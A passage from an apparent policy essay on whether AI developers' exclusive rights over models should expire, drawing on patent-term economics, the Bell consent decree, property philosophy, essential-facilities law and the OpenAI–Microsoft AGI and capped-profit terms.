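A more gradual decline is probably closer to what happens in AI. Suppose the profit from a model halves every year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a developer with a three-year right would earn 91 per cent of the model's lifetime profit, and one with a five-year right would earn 98 per cent. So a short term on each model would cost its developer little, although the public would also gain less from a model that few people still wanted.

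This probably understates what the developer would lose if the law also required it to publish the weights at the end of the term. Customers might choose the free older model over the developer's current one, and rivals could study the weights to improve their own models. In either case, the developer would earn less from its next model once the older one's protection expired.

### When Bell had to share its patents

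Exclusivity can also stop other people from building on an invention, a harm that Nordhaus's model leaves out. Two studies measured this harm using patents that lost their force early.

In 1949 the US government sued the Bell System, the telephone monopoly owned by AT&T. Bell's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, made more than 90 per cent of the country's telecommunications equipment, and its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Bell could no longer enter any business except telecommunications, and it had to license its existing patents without royalties. The decree covered 7,820 patents, which had an average of 7.5 years left.

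*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compares how often other companies' patents cited Bell's patents and similar patents. Inventors who built on a Bell patent still had to cite it, even though they could now use it for free. The study matched 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949 with 70,180 other patents of the same age, technology class and number of earlier citations. Until 1954, other companies cited both groups about equally. They began to cite Bell's patents more in 1955, when Bell had already proposed compulsory licensing as a settlement. The difference disappeared in 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

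From 1955 to 1960, others cited Bell's patents 17 per cent more than they would have without the decree. The increase was 32 per cent among individual inventors and young, small companies, and about 6 per cent among the rest. General Electric and three other large companies already had patent agreements with Bell, so the decree changed little for them, and their citations of Bell's patents did not rise. This is good evidence that free access caused the increase, because a general surge of interest in Bell's technology should have raised these companies' citations too.

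Almost none of the increase came from telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A rival could use Bell's patents to make a better telephone but had hardly anyone to sell it to. In the journal version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) again report a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

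Bell did not cut its research much. It built on its own patents slightly less often, but this drop was less than a third as large as the rise among other companies. Bell Labs' staff grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960. But regulators set Bell's prices to give it a return on its capital, and it could still charge reasonable royalties on new patents. An AI developer that lost its exclusivity would have no such guarantee and might reduce its research much more.

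### Patents that courts struck down

Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, studied what happened after a US appeals court ruled on whether patents were valid. Directly comparing upheld patents with invalidated ones could be misleading, because an owner might fight harder for a patent in a promising field, where other inventors would also be more active.

Galasso and Schankerman solved this problem by using the court's random assignment of judges. A computer picks three for each case, and the share of votes that individual judges cast against patents ranged from 24 to 76 per cent. A patent's survival therefore depended partly on luck, which allowed the researchers to separate the effect of losing a patent from the effect of the invention's qualities.

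Across 1,357 court rulings from 1983 to 2008, invalidating a patent raised later citations to it by about 50 per cent on average. The increase began only after two years, which suggests that new inventors needed time to enter the field. News coverage of the ruling would have raised citations sooner.

The effect differed greatly between fields. Citations rose in computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. Galasso and Schankerman checked two of these results using measures other than citations. Companies applied for approval of more new devices after courts struck down medical instrument patents, but the number of related clinical trials did not clearly change after courts struck down drug patents.

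The whole effect came from small companies building on large companies' patents. When a large company lost a patent, small companies' citations to it rose by about 520 per cent. Galasso and Schankerman think the likely cause is that licence negotiations had broken down. A patent owner may not know whether a start-up's idea is worth $10 million or $100 million, and may set a fee that only the $100 million idea could support. A start-up with the $10 million idea then gives up, although a lower fee would have left both sides better off.

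They also warn against concluding that the law should abolish patents in these fields. Companies invented these products expecting to profit from patents. Without that prospect, they might have invented less, and they would have had more reason to work on things they could keep secret.

### How much of this applies to AI

AI resembles the fields where open access helped most, because it is part of computing and a few large companies hold inventions that many small ones want to build on. If a developer's terms of use forbid training competing models on its outputs, a start-up may be unable to get permission at any price, so the barrier could be higher than for many of the patents in these studies.

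But both studies concern patents, which had already disclosed the inventions, and the decree also required Bell to share technical information. If a frontier developer's patents ended, its weights and most of its training methods would still be secret, so the effect on other inventors would probably be much smaller than 17 or 50 per cent. Releasing the weights could have a larger effect, because it would give other companies a working product and not just a description of one.

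Lack of computing power could then hold back start-ups, as lack of access to customers held back Bell's rivals. A start-up with free weights could do little with them if it had too few chips to run them, much like an equipment maker that had free use of Bell's patents but no telephone company to sell to. Adapting a finished model takes far less computing power than training a new one, so start-ups could still build specialised products. But they would be less likely to challenge the developer at the frontier, just as Bell's rivals made little progress in telephones.

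Neither study measures how an expiry date announced in advance would affect investment, because Bell and the other patent owners had already spent their money when they lost their rights. The studies show what other inventors gained from access to existing inventions. A legislature that set a short term because of these results would overlook the inventions that companies might abandon if they knew their rights would end early.

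Galasso and Schankerman's warning about secrecy is especially relevant to AI. A law that shortened patents but left trade secrets without a time limit would give developers another reason to stop patenting and to publish less. If a government wants outsiders to build on AI inventions sooner, requiring disclosure after a few years would work better than only cutting the patent term.

### Repayment without governing power

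The repayment formula gives the same answer wherever the profit comes from. Suppose the developer in the earlier example had to open its model to every competitor but received $20 billion a year in royalties. It would recover its $100 billion in 6.9 years, just as if it had kept the model to itself, but it would no longer decide who could use the model or when to withdraw it.

Gallini and Scotchmer argue that if everyone can observe an invention's cost and value, the government should pay for it on delivery out of general taxation instead of granting a patent, so that users avoid monopoly prices. Patents are useful when companies know more about a project's prospects than the government does, because a company that invests badly loses its own money. This is a good reason to let AI developers profit from selling their models for a time.

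Nordhaus's model leaves out the power a developer may hold over other people. The only harm it includes from a longer term is deadweight loss, the value lost when people go without the invention. If a developer could switch off a police force's systems but charged a price that every force could afford, there would be no deadweight loss, so its control would count as harmless in the model however long it lasted. An economist could add a yearly cost for concentrated power, which would shorten the best term, but people would first have to agree on its size. A yearly cost would also leave out the danger that the developer could use its power to prevent the term from ending.

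In practice, it is hard to separate income from control completely. A developer that cannot choose its customers may earn less, and investors may want votes to stop managers from wasting their money. These are reasons to leave investors enough control to protect their return while they are still earning it, but not to make that control permanent. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, profits after year 20 account for only $27 billion of the $200 billion that a perpetual right would be worth in the example. The developer could replace them by earning about $23.1 billion a year instead of $20 billion during the first 20 years. If it were offered this and still insisted on permanent control, it would need a justification other than repaying its investors.

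## Whether the right should end once AI becomes essential infrastructure

A developer may recover its investment and still control a system that other people can no longer do without. A hospital, a court or an army that has built its work around one model might reach that point after 20 years or after two. The case for ending the developer's control at that point has three steps:

1. Some rights to exclude others are fair only while those others have alternatives.
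2. People and states may lose their alternatives to a developer's AI.
3. If they do, the developer's exclusive control should end, or at least shrink.

Under this argument, the right would not expire after a fixed number of years. A developer could lose it early, or keep it forever if its customers can always go elsewhere.

### The last water hole and the only drug

In Nozick's example, a man fairly acquires a water hole in a desert that has plenty of others. If the others then dry up through no fault of his, he may no longer charge whatever he likes for the water. Similarly, the owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked sailor off it as a trespasser. Both limits follow from the Lockean proviso.

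Nozick's drug researcher, by contrast, may refuse to sell even to patients who will die without the drug, because the chemicals she used are still easy to buy. Nozick compares her with the only surgeon able to perform a certain operation, who eats to stay alive and keep working. Her eating leaves nobody else short of food, so it does not break the proviso, however badly patients need her. In Nozick's theory, therefore, other people's need limits an owner's right only if he is keeping from them something they could have used if he had not taken it.

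By this standard a model looks like the drug, since nobody could use it before the developer built it. Nozick says in a note that the water hole case would be different if the owner's precautions had kept the hole from drying up. A developer can similarly argue that the model would not exist without its work.

But the comparison also depends on what went into the model. Copying a book to train a model doesn't use the book up, so training data resembles the researcher's chemicals as long as later developers can copy it too. Later developers couldn't do that if one developer had bought exclusive access to a large archive. Chips and electricity are different because two companies can't use the same chip or unit of power at once, so a developer that held most of the supply would look more like the owner of the water hole.

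Dependence can also destroy the alternatives. Suppose hospitals replace most of their radiologists with a model, and few people train as radiologists. If the developer then withdraws the model, patients will be worse off than if nobody had built it. The drug researcher's patients do not face this danger, because if she stops selling the drug, they are back where they started.

Nozick could reply that the developer never took the radiologists from anyone, and that he does not count harm done by competing with other sellers. That exemption covers the radiologists, who lost their customers, but not the patients. On a strict reading, the developer still has not broken the proviso. But the idea behind the proviso is that a person's property should not leave others worse off than they would have been without it, and anyone who accepts that idea has a good reason to limit the developer's right here.

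Even then, the limit would be modest. Nozick says that the owner of the water hole may not charge what he likes and that the owner of the island may not send the sailor away, but he does not say that either loses his property. So if a developer is like the owner of the water hole, Nozick's theory supports fair prices and a duty to serve, but not ending the developer's ownership.

### When circumstances change

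The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron goes further than Nozick, because he lets other people's needs change what an owner is entitled to. His *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (2004) restates an argument from his 1992 article "Superseding Historic Injustice". Several groups live on a large plain, each with its own waterhole. While there are enough waterholes for everyone, a group may fairly tell its neighbours to use their own. One year, all but one of the waterholes in the east dry up. The group that holds the remaining one may no longer turn the others away, and may have to ration the water so that everyone in the east has enough.

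Waldron mainly wants to show that an injustice can lapse in the same way. If the neighbours had forced their way in before the drought, they would have done wrong, but once the drought came they would be entitled to stay. He reasons that if circumstances affect whether taking something is just, they must also affect whether keeping it is just. This is a strong argument against the view that acquiring something fairly gives the owner a permanent right to it.

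Waldron's argument does not support an expiry date, because in his view the change in circumstances matters, not the passing of time. The duty to share may also end. In a version of his example where the neighbours are stranded at the last waterhole, the group that controls it must share at least until the neighbours can practicably move elsewhere. A developer could argue on this basis that its exclusive right should return once a competitor offers a good substitute. But nobody could restore that right if a government had already made the developer publish its model weights.

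Patton objects in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession* that Waldron shows only that supersession is possible, and only in certain limited circumstances. Patton is concerned with land taken unjustly from Indigenous Australians, but a developer could similarly argue that someone would have to show that its customers had really lost their alternatives to its AI.

The work a developer put into its model is a better argument for paying the developer than for letting it refuse access. The developer might point out that it made the model, whereas nobody made the water. But if the group had dug a deep well at great expense, most people would probably still say that it could not leave its neighbours to die of thirst, though the neighbours should help pay for the well.

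### How to tell when a service is essential

American law has long dealt with businesses that others cannot do without. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) describes the features that public utilities tend to share. They provide inputs to many other activities, and they usually sell services, which customers cannot resell, rather than goods. Competition between them is also limited, because one or a few companies can serve the whole market most efficiently, the service becomes more valuable as more people use it, or customers find it too difficult or expensive to switch. In some industries, such as the postal service, providers also have to connect with each other.

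Utility law has covered railways, banks, grain elevators and blacksmiths. Sitaraman says that lawmakers decided what to include by analogy, relying more on family resemblance than on a checklist. This flexible approach works for a legislature deciding whether to regulate an industry, but it is too vague for a clause that automatically ends a company's rights, because the company could not tell in advance what would end them.

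The courts developed a stricter test for competitors who need access to a monopolist's facilities. MCI, a telephone company, needed to connect to AT&T's local network. In the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983), a federal appeals court heard AT&T's appeal against a $1.8 billion judgment in MCI's favour. As Stanford University's *The AT&T Breakup* sets out, the essential facilities test has four parts:

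1. A monopolist controls the facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide access.

In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court said it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and saw no need to accept or reject it. Customers of a rival had complained that Verizon, the local telephone company in New York, filled rivals' orders late. The Court ruled for Verizon. It warned that forced sharing may discourage both sides from investing, may help competitors collude, and requires courts to act as "central planners" who set prices and terms. It added that the doctrine serves no purpose where a regulator can already compel access. Spulber and Yoo (2007), in *Mandating Access to Telecom and the Internet*, thought it unclear whether later courts would read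 the opinion as barring every such claim.

The Court also distinguished between a product that a company already sells and something internal that it has never offered to anyone. It had earlier upheld a verdict against a ski company that stopped selling a joint ticket with a smaller rival and refused to sell its own tickets to the rival even at full price. Verizon, by contrast, had never chosen to lease out parts of its network. By analogy, a court might hear a claim from a start-up that loses access to a model the developer sells to everyone else, though the claim would be weak. A start-up that wants the secret weights would have almost no claim. A government that wanted exclusive control over weights to end once people depend on the AI would need a new law.

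In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson and Celani (2026) propose a test for whether an AI service counts as infrastructure. It does if its customers rely on it and would find it hard to switch, its provider also competes with them, and the provider can quietly give them worse service. An auditor could measure the last of these. For example, the auditor would flag a service if, throughout a week, rivals' slowest requests took over 15 per cent longer than the slowest requests from the provider's own products, with no documented reason.

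This test is much easier to apply than Sitaraman's list, and it does not require a service to be indispensable. But like the MCI test, it protects competitors, and a hospital does not compete with the developer whose model reads its scans. If the developer sold no medical products, the hospital could depend completely on the model, and the model would still not count as infrastructure.

A sunset clause needs a test that covers users who cannot quickly replace an AI service. The test could compare how long they would need to replace it with how much notice the developer must give before withdrawing it. If a hospital needs 18 months to test and install another model but its contract guarantees only three months' notice, it could be left without a practical alternative for 15 months. A regulator could declare a service essential once a large share of hospitals, banks or public agencies had such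 a gap. The developer could keep its exclusive right by closing the gap, either by promising longer notice or by making it easier to switch.

### Chips, cloud, models and applications

AI is built in layers: chips, the cloud companies that rent out computing power, models, and applications. Each layer depends on those below it. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) find in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that a few companies dominate several of these layers and that some of them operate in more than one.

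Chips are the hardest layer to duplicate. Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) describes production as highly concentrated among companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. But chips are goods, so a hospital that owns them can keep running its software even if Nvidia refuses to sell it more, at least until the chips wear out. A chip shortage threatens companies that want to build new models more than people who use existing ones.

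Cloud computing fits Sitaraman's description better. It is a service that most other AI businesses need, and Equitable Growth notes that switching providers can be difficult and costly. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received 67 per cent of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). Ramzanali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, compares them to the railways, whose prices American states and Congress regulated when the railways carried 90 per cent of the country's coal. But the three companies compete, and Amazon lost two percentage points of market share in a year while Google gained two, so a court applying the MCI test would struggle to find a monopolist.

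Sales of access to models are even more concentrated. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, cite estimates that Anthropic received 40 per cent of the spending in 2025, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. OpenAI had half at the end of 2023. Since the leader lost almost half its share in two years, no developer seems to control the only supply, as the owner of a single water hole would. The best open-weight model is also about three months behind the best closed one, so most users have a substitute that no developer can withdraw.

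Ramzanali and Rajan reply that rapid changes of leader may produce a "serial monopoly", in which each company has great power for a few months after releasing a new model. They argue that small leads can compound in a fast-moving field and become permanent. If that happened, the case for intervention would be strong. But in the figures they cite, the early leader fell behind, so it had not happened by the end of 2025.

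They also describe the case of Windsurf, a start-up whose application writes code using other companies' models. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would cut off the start-up's direct access to some Claude models within five days. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd" to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic also had a coding product that competed with Windsurf.

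Some of Windsurf's users left for other applications, but the company survived. Its sale to OpenAI fell through for other reasons. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive as part of a $2.4 billion deal, and another start-up bought the rest of the company. Windsurf now offers more than 20 models, including Claude. The case is good evidence that a developer can hurt a customer that becomes a rival, but it also suggests that Claude was not strictly essential to Windsurf. The users who left had even less trouble finding an alternative, which makes applications the layer least like a utility.

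States may have fewer options than start-ups. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, reports that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models and said the government had not given it specific details of the security concern (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access*, 2026). In response, India's government began planning AI infrastructure under domestic control (Kumar, *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, 2026).

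In this case, a government cut off access, not the developer. Ending Anthropic's exclusive rights would not have helped Indian users while the weights stayed on American servers, but the order could not have blocked access to weights that were already public. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes that complete independence in AI is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on the United States or China.

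By these tests, no single frontier model was essential infrastructure in late 2026. Advanced chips and cloud computing come closer, but a developer's rights over its model do not cover them. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on much larger technology companies for both. If those companies are the bottleneck, ending a developer's control over its model would leave the bottleneck in place.

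A different problem could arise if people came to need frontier AI but could get it equally well from any of three companies. The three would be essential together, but none would be essential alone, so it would be arbitrary to end only one company's right. Utility law avoids this problem because it can impose the same duties on every company in an industry, as it did with railways.

### Duties to serve as an alternative to expiry

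Utility law usually leaves a business with its owners and requires them to serve all customers at fair prices. English courts have imposed such a duty on innkeepers since at least the 14th century, according to Ramzanali and Rajan. The law has aims beyond fair prices, which Sitaraman says include reliable service, universal access, an end to favouritism between similar customers, and the protection of democracy from oligarchy.

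Ramzanali and Rajan would bar model developers from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers in price, speed or quality. A developer could still offer different levels of service at different prices, and could refuse criminals or people who misuse the model. Under this rule, Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf. For the cloud layer, Narechania, in *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain*, suggests a public cloud service to set a benchmark for fair prices. He also suggests technical standards that make it easier to switch providers.

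These duties match the philosophical cases more closely than expiry does, since neither Nozick nor Waldron takes the water hole away from its owner. Duties can also end when competition returns.

They also protect users in ways that expiry would not. Once a developer's exclusive right ends, nobody has to provide the service. A hospital could copy the weights, but it would have to find its own chips and engineers and fix security flaws itself. Small clinics might be worse off than under a regulated monopoly. A developer that still runs the model can also block someone who uses it to plan an attack, but nobody can recall weights once they are published.

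Expiry adds a way to escape the developer's decisions. A neutrality rule requires a developer to treat similar customers alike, but the developer could still treat them all badly. It could change how its model answers political questions, or retire a version that courts had spent years testing, without discriminating against anyone. A regulator could forbid particular changes, but only if it knew about them and was willing to act. Sitaraman mentions critics who regard the whole field as regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to their own advantage. A court that held a copy of the weights could keep running the version it trusted without permission from the company or the regulator.

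Dependence is therefore a good reason to impose duties to serve, but a weaker reason to end exclusive control. The case for expiry is stronger when the harm comes from the developer's power over what the system does, or when the regulator cannot be trusted. A government could also use both, by requiring a developer to keep serving its customers while letting them run older versions themselves.

### Government control and the penalty for success

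Libertarians object that any such scheme would put politicians in charge of AI. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes both full nationalisation and partial government ownership, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public own half of each large AI company. Thierer describes markets as a process of discovery, in which companies try many ideas and customers show which work. If the government part-owned the companies, he argues, officials would instead have to decide which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop. He also sees a danger to free speech.

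This is a serious objection to state ownership, but much of it does not apply to letting an exclusive right expire. When the right ends, more companies can experiment with the technology, and the government does not have to own or run anything. Thierer also accepts some regulation, preferring broad taxes and generally applicable rules, which could include a duty not to discriminate. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) likewise opposes nationalisation but calls for the state to act as a referee.

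Thierer's worry about official discretion applies to a right that ends when AI becomes essential, because somebody has to decide when that has happened. A government could threaten to declare a company's model essential unless the company did the government a favour. A fixed date would not give officials this power.

A developer could also complain that the rule punishes success, because a company would lose its exclusive right if its model became indispensable but keep it if nobody wanted the model. In the earlier example, a developer spent $100 billion and earned $20 billion a year. If its model became essential after four years and its profit then stopped, it would have recovered only about $66 billion in today's money, at a discount rate of 10 per cent. Investors who expected this might never have paid for the model. If the government instead capped the developer's prices so that it earned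 $8 billion a year for another ten years, it would recover the rest.

The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Trinko*, saying that the chance to charge monopoly prices attracts the talent and risk-taking that lead to innovation. But it added "at least for a short period", and investors who have already had the return they required have less reason to object if the right then ends. A law could therefore guarantee a minimum term. If a developer's model became essential during that term, the developer would have duties to serve but would keep its exclusive right.

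The complaint is also stronger against some tests than others. If a right ended when a model reached a certain number of users, a developer might turn customers away to stay below the limit. If it ended instead when users could no longer switch, a developer could keep both its customers and its right by making switching easy. Besanson and Celani say their aim is not to punish scale, and a test based on switching fits that aim better than one based on size.

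Yet sometimes users cannot switch because nobody else can make anything as good. Such a developer resembles Nozick's surgeon, and others' need for its skill gives them little claim to take control of what it made. They have a much better claim if it bought the chips its rivals needed, or if it encouraged hospitals to give up their radiologists and then threatened to leave. A fair rule would have to distinguish between these causes of dependence, which a count of users who cannot switch does not do.

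## Ending a right by date, by event or by amount earned

Whatever ends a right is its trigger, and there are three main kinds. A date trigger ends the right on a day that everyone knows in advance, as with a patent. If a law ends a developer's exclusive right on 31 December 2036, nobody has to judge when the right ends. An event trigger ends the right when something happens, for example when a model passes a certain test or when users can no longer switch. In the case of switching, somebody has to decide when that has happened. An amount trigger ends the right when the holder has earned a certain sum.

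| | Date | Event | Amount earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can tell that it has happened | Anyone | Experts, and at first perhaps only the developer's staff | Auditors who can see the accounts |
| Who gains by disputing it | Almost nobody, though the holder gains from an extension | Whoever loses rights when it happens, by denying it, and whoever gains them, by declaring it early | The holder, by reporting less income |
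| How it copes with unexpected speed | Badly, because the date stays the same | Well, if the law names the right event | Well, if profits grow as fast as the technology |
| What investors can plan | How long they have, but not how much they will earn | Neither | The most they can earn, but not how long it will take |

An end date is easy to check, but it can't adjust to surprises. Suppose a legislature grants a company a ten-year right in 2026, and by 2030 most hospitals cannot work without the company's model. The right would still have six years to run. If progress stalled instead, the right might end before investors had recovered their money. A limit based on an event or an amount earned can adjust to the pace of the technology, but only if people can agree on how to measure the event or amount. OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, had an event trigger in their contract for almost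 seven years before giving it up.

### A licence that would end at AGI

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Once OpenAI achieved AGI, exclusive rights to the technology would return to OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests that this was probably an easy concession at the time.

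Microsoft and OpenAI started with more than one idea of what AGI was. OpenAI's announcement described a system that could match world experts in their fields and master more fields than any one human. The contract, which became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. A model that knew more law, medicine and physics than any person, but could not manage a project for a month, would fit the announcement's description but might not meet the contract's definition.

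The contract's definition is also hard to apply. Reuters asks whether anyone could measure a system's performance at most work before companies used it, and what would happen if legal or ethical concerns slowed that use. The economic value of many jobs is also difficult to define.

Ticong (2025) explains in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* that OpenAI's board had sole authority to decide whether AGI had been reached. If the board declared AGI, Microsoft could keep using existing models but risked losing access to later ones. Without a declaration, Microsoft's access ran through 2030, according to Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI itself.

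In 2023 the companies agreed on a test that seemed more concrete. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information, a technology news site, on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the report, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

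This test named a sum of money but was still an event trigger, because it was met once OpenAI built systems capable of earning $100 billion, whether or not it had earned that sum. The parties could therefore have argued about a sales forecast instead of about intelligence. The change gave Microsoft some protection against an early declaration, because its rights would now last at least until the investors had a good prospect of receiving their full return.

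By 2025 much more depended on the clause. Microsoft had put in more than $13 billion and built its Copilot products on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's board had the power to declare AGI, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried it would do so too soon. OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20 per cent of its revenue, and Reuters notes that these payments would essentially stop at AGI. A declaration would therefore have saved OpenAI about $2 billion on every $10 billion of revenue.

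### The panel and the dates

The companies changed the terms in October 2025 and again on 27 April 2026. The table lists three of Microsoft's rights under each agreement, as described in OpenAI's announcements (OpenAI, 2025, 2026).

| Microsoft's right | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive licence | Until AGI | Licence becomes non-exclusive |
| Use of models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
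| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until a panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The October agreement took the final decision away from OpenAI's board by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft also won the right to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. It stood to lose less from a declaration because its licence for models and products would now continue after AGI.

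A panel can remove a conflict of interest, but its members would still have needed to agree on what counted as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the same system can count as AGI under one working definition and not under another, and argues that more evidence about what it can do will not settle the matter. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument mathematically, treating a claim of AGI as undefined until someone specifies the tasks, their weights, how to score them and what resources the system may use. A contract could specify all of these, but the parties would negotiate each one knowing how much money depended on it.

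Both companies' chief executives had doubts about the term "AGI". According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before the new agreement. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had dismissed the idea of claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

### Why the event became a date

In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the two companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later they announced that the revenue share would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads those words as the end of the AGI clause. OpenAI said it wanted certainty and greater predictability.

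Predictability had become more valuable because AGI no longer seemed far away. Altman had told CNBC in February that OpenAI was not making new deals that stop at AGI because, according to Reuters, he saw AGI as a "near-term thing". OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and buyers would want to know whether it would owe Microsoft a fifth of its revenue for years or stop paying once experts decided that AGI had been reached.

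Both companies also gained something. Microsoft's payments from OpenAI would no longer depend on AGI, and OpenAI gained a cap on their total and the freedom to sell all its products through any cloud company. That freedom may have mattered to OpenAI as much as the trouble with the definition, since Amazon had agreed in February to invest up to $50 billion in the company. So vagueness may not have been the only reason the two companies dropped the clause. But if either had thought the clause a workable way to end a right, it could have kept AGI as the trigger for at least one of the main terms.

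On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Information Age reports that other experts questioned this. Under the October terms, OpenAI could have formally declared AGI and asked the panel to settle the dispute. If the panel had agreed, the payments to Microsoft would have ended more than four years earlier than they now will.

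The remark had no effect on the contract. Reporters asked Brockman whether the remark was a formal declaration. He replied that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack that Siegler quotes.

Event triggers have worked better in other industries. Insurers sell catastrophe bonds to investors who agree to bear part of the loss from a hurricane or flood. Reuters describes a five-year legal fight over what one such arrangement covered after a 2008 hurricane. Newer bonds tend to depend on something outsiders can measure, such as the wind speed at a particular place. When one drug company buys another, it may owe an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date.

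An AI law could copy this by naming a measurable event, such as a score on a secret test or the share of hospitals that could not replace a model within their notice period. Such measures can miss what people care about. A model can pass a test without changing how anyone works, just as a hurricane can flood a city without strong winds at the weather station. A legislature has to accept some such errors in exchange for fewer lawsuits.

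### Whose rights the clause limited

The AGI clause limited an investor's rights but not the developer's control. If AGI had arrived, Microsoft would have lost its exclusive licence, while OpenAI would have kept the weights, gone on choosing its customers and stopped sharing its revenue. The clause would therefore have concentrated control over the most powerful models in one company. Someone who trusted OpenAI's nonprofit board more than Microsoft might have welcomed that, but a sunset on a developer's exclusivity would have the opposite effect.

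A public version of the rule would also reverse the incentives. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft from disputing it. If reaching AGI had meant that OpenAI lost its exclusive right to its models, Brockman would probably have been slower to tell reporters that the AGI era had begun. Under the October terms, the panel had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI. A public version would have to let someone else, such as a regulator or a group of customers, start the process, and give the panel access to the developer's unreleased models.

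OpenAI and Microsoft could also rewrite the clause whenever both agreed, and they did so repeatedly without asking anyone who might have benefited from it. A legislature can amend a statute too, but it has to act in public.

### OpenAI's capped returns

OpenAI also tried a limit based on amount. In 2019 it created a company, controlled by its nonprofit, that could take money from investors but capped their returns. Any return above the cap would go to the nonprofit. *OpenAI LP*, its announcement that March, set the cap for the first investors at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion.

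In a July 2019 email that GeekWire found in court filings, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining". Microsoft's own plans support her view. In early 2023 it was aiming for a return of $92 billion on investments of about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That is about seven times its money, which suggests that investors will fund a risky developer for far less than a hundredfold return.

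OpenAI removed the caps before they could limit anyone's return. In December 2024 it announced that it would end the capped-profit structure. Microsoft had supplied 85 per cent of the investors' money under the 2019 partnership, which gave it an effective veto over major changes, so a company subject to the cap had a say in removing it. Newer investors also pressed for the change, as those who had put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not finish converting to a for-profit company within two years.

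The public, which the nonprofit was supposed to benefit, had no vote. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan on the public's behalf and did not oppose it, though the California attorney general said he had secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets. Fortune reports that OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. Microsoft received a 27 per cent stake worth about $135 billion, already more than the return it had targeted. The nonprofit kept control of the company and now holds shares in it instead of a right to everything above the caps.

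If investors had reached the cap, the nonprofit would have received more of the profits, but OpenAI would still have controlled its models and decided who could use them. To limit control with an earnings cap, a law would have to end the exclusive right once its holder had earned a set amount.

### Roads that tolls have paid for

Governments have done this with roads. A private company builds a highway, collects tolls for a time and then hands the road over to the state. The usual contract lasts for a fixed number of years, but nobody can predict traffic decades ahead. If too few drivers come, the company may go bankrupt or press the government for better terms. Engel, Fischer and Galetovic (2001), in *Least-Present-Value-of-Revenue Auctions and Highway Franchising*, propose letting the length of the contract adjust:

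1. The government sets the toll and a discount rate.
2. Each company bids the total revenue, in today's money, that it would accept for building and running the road.
3. The lowest bid wins.
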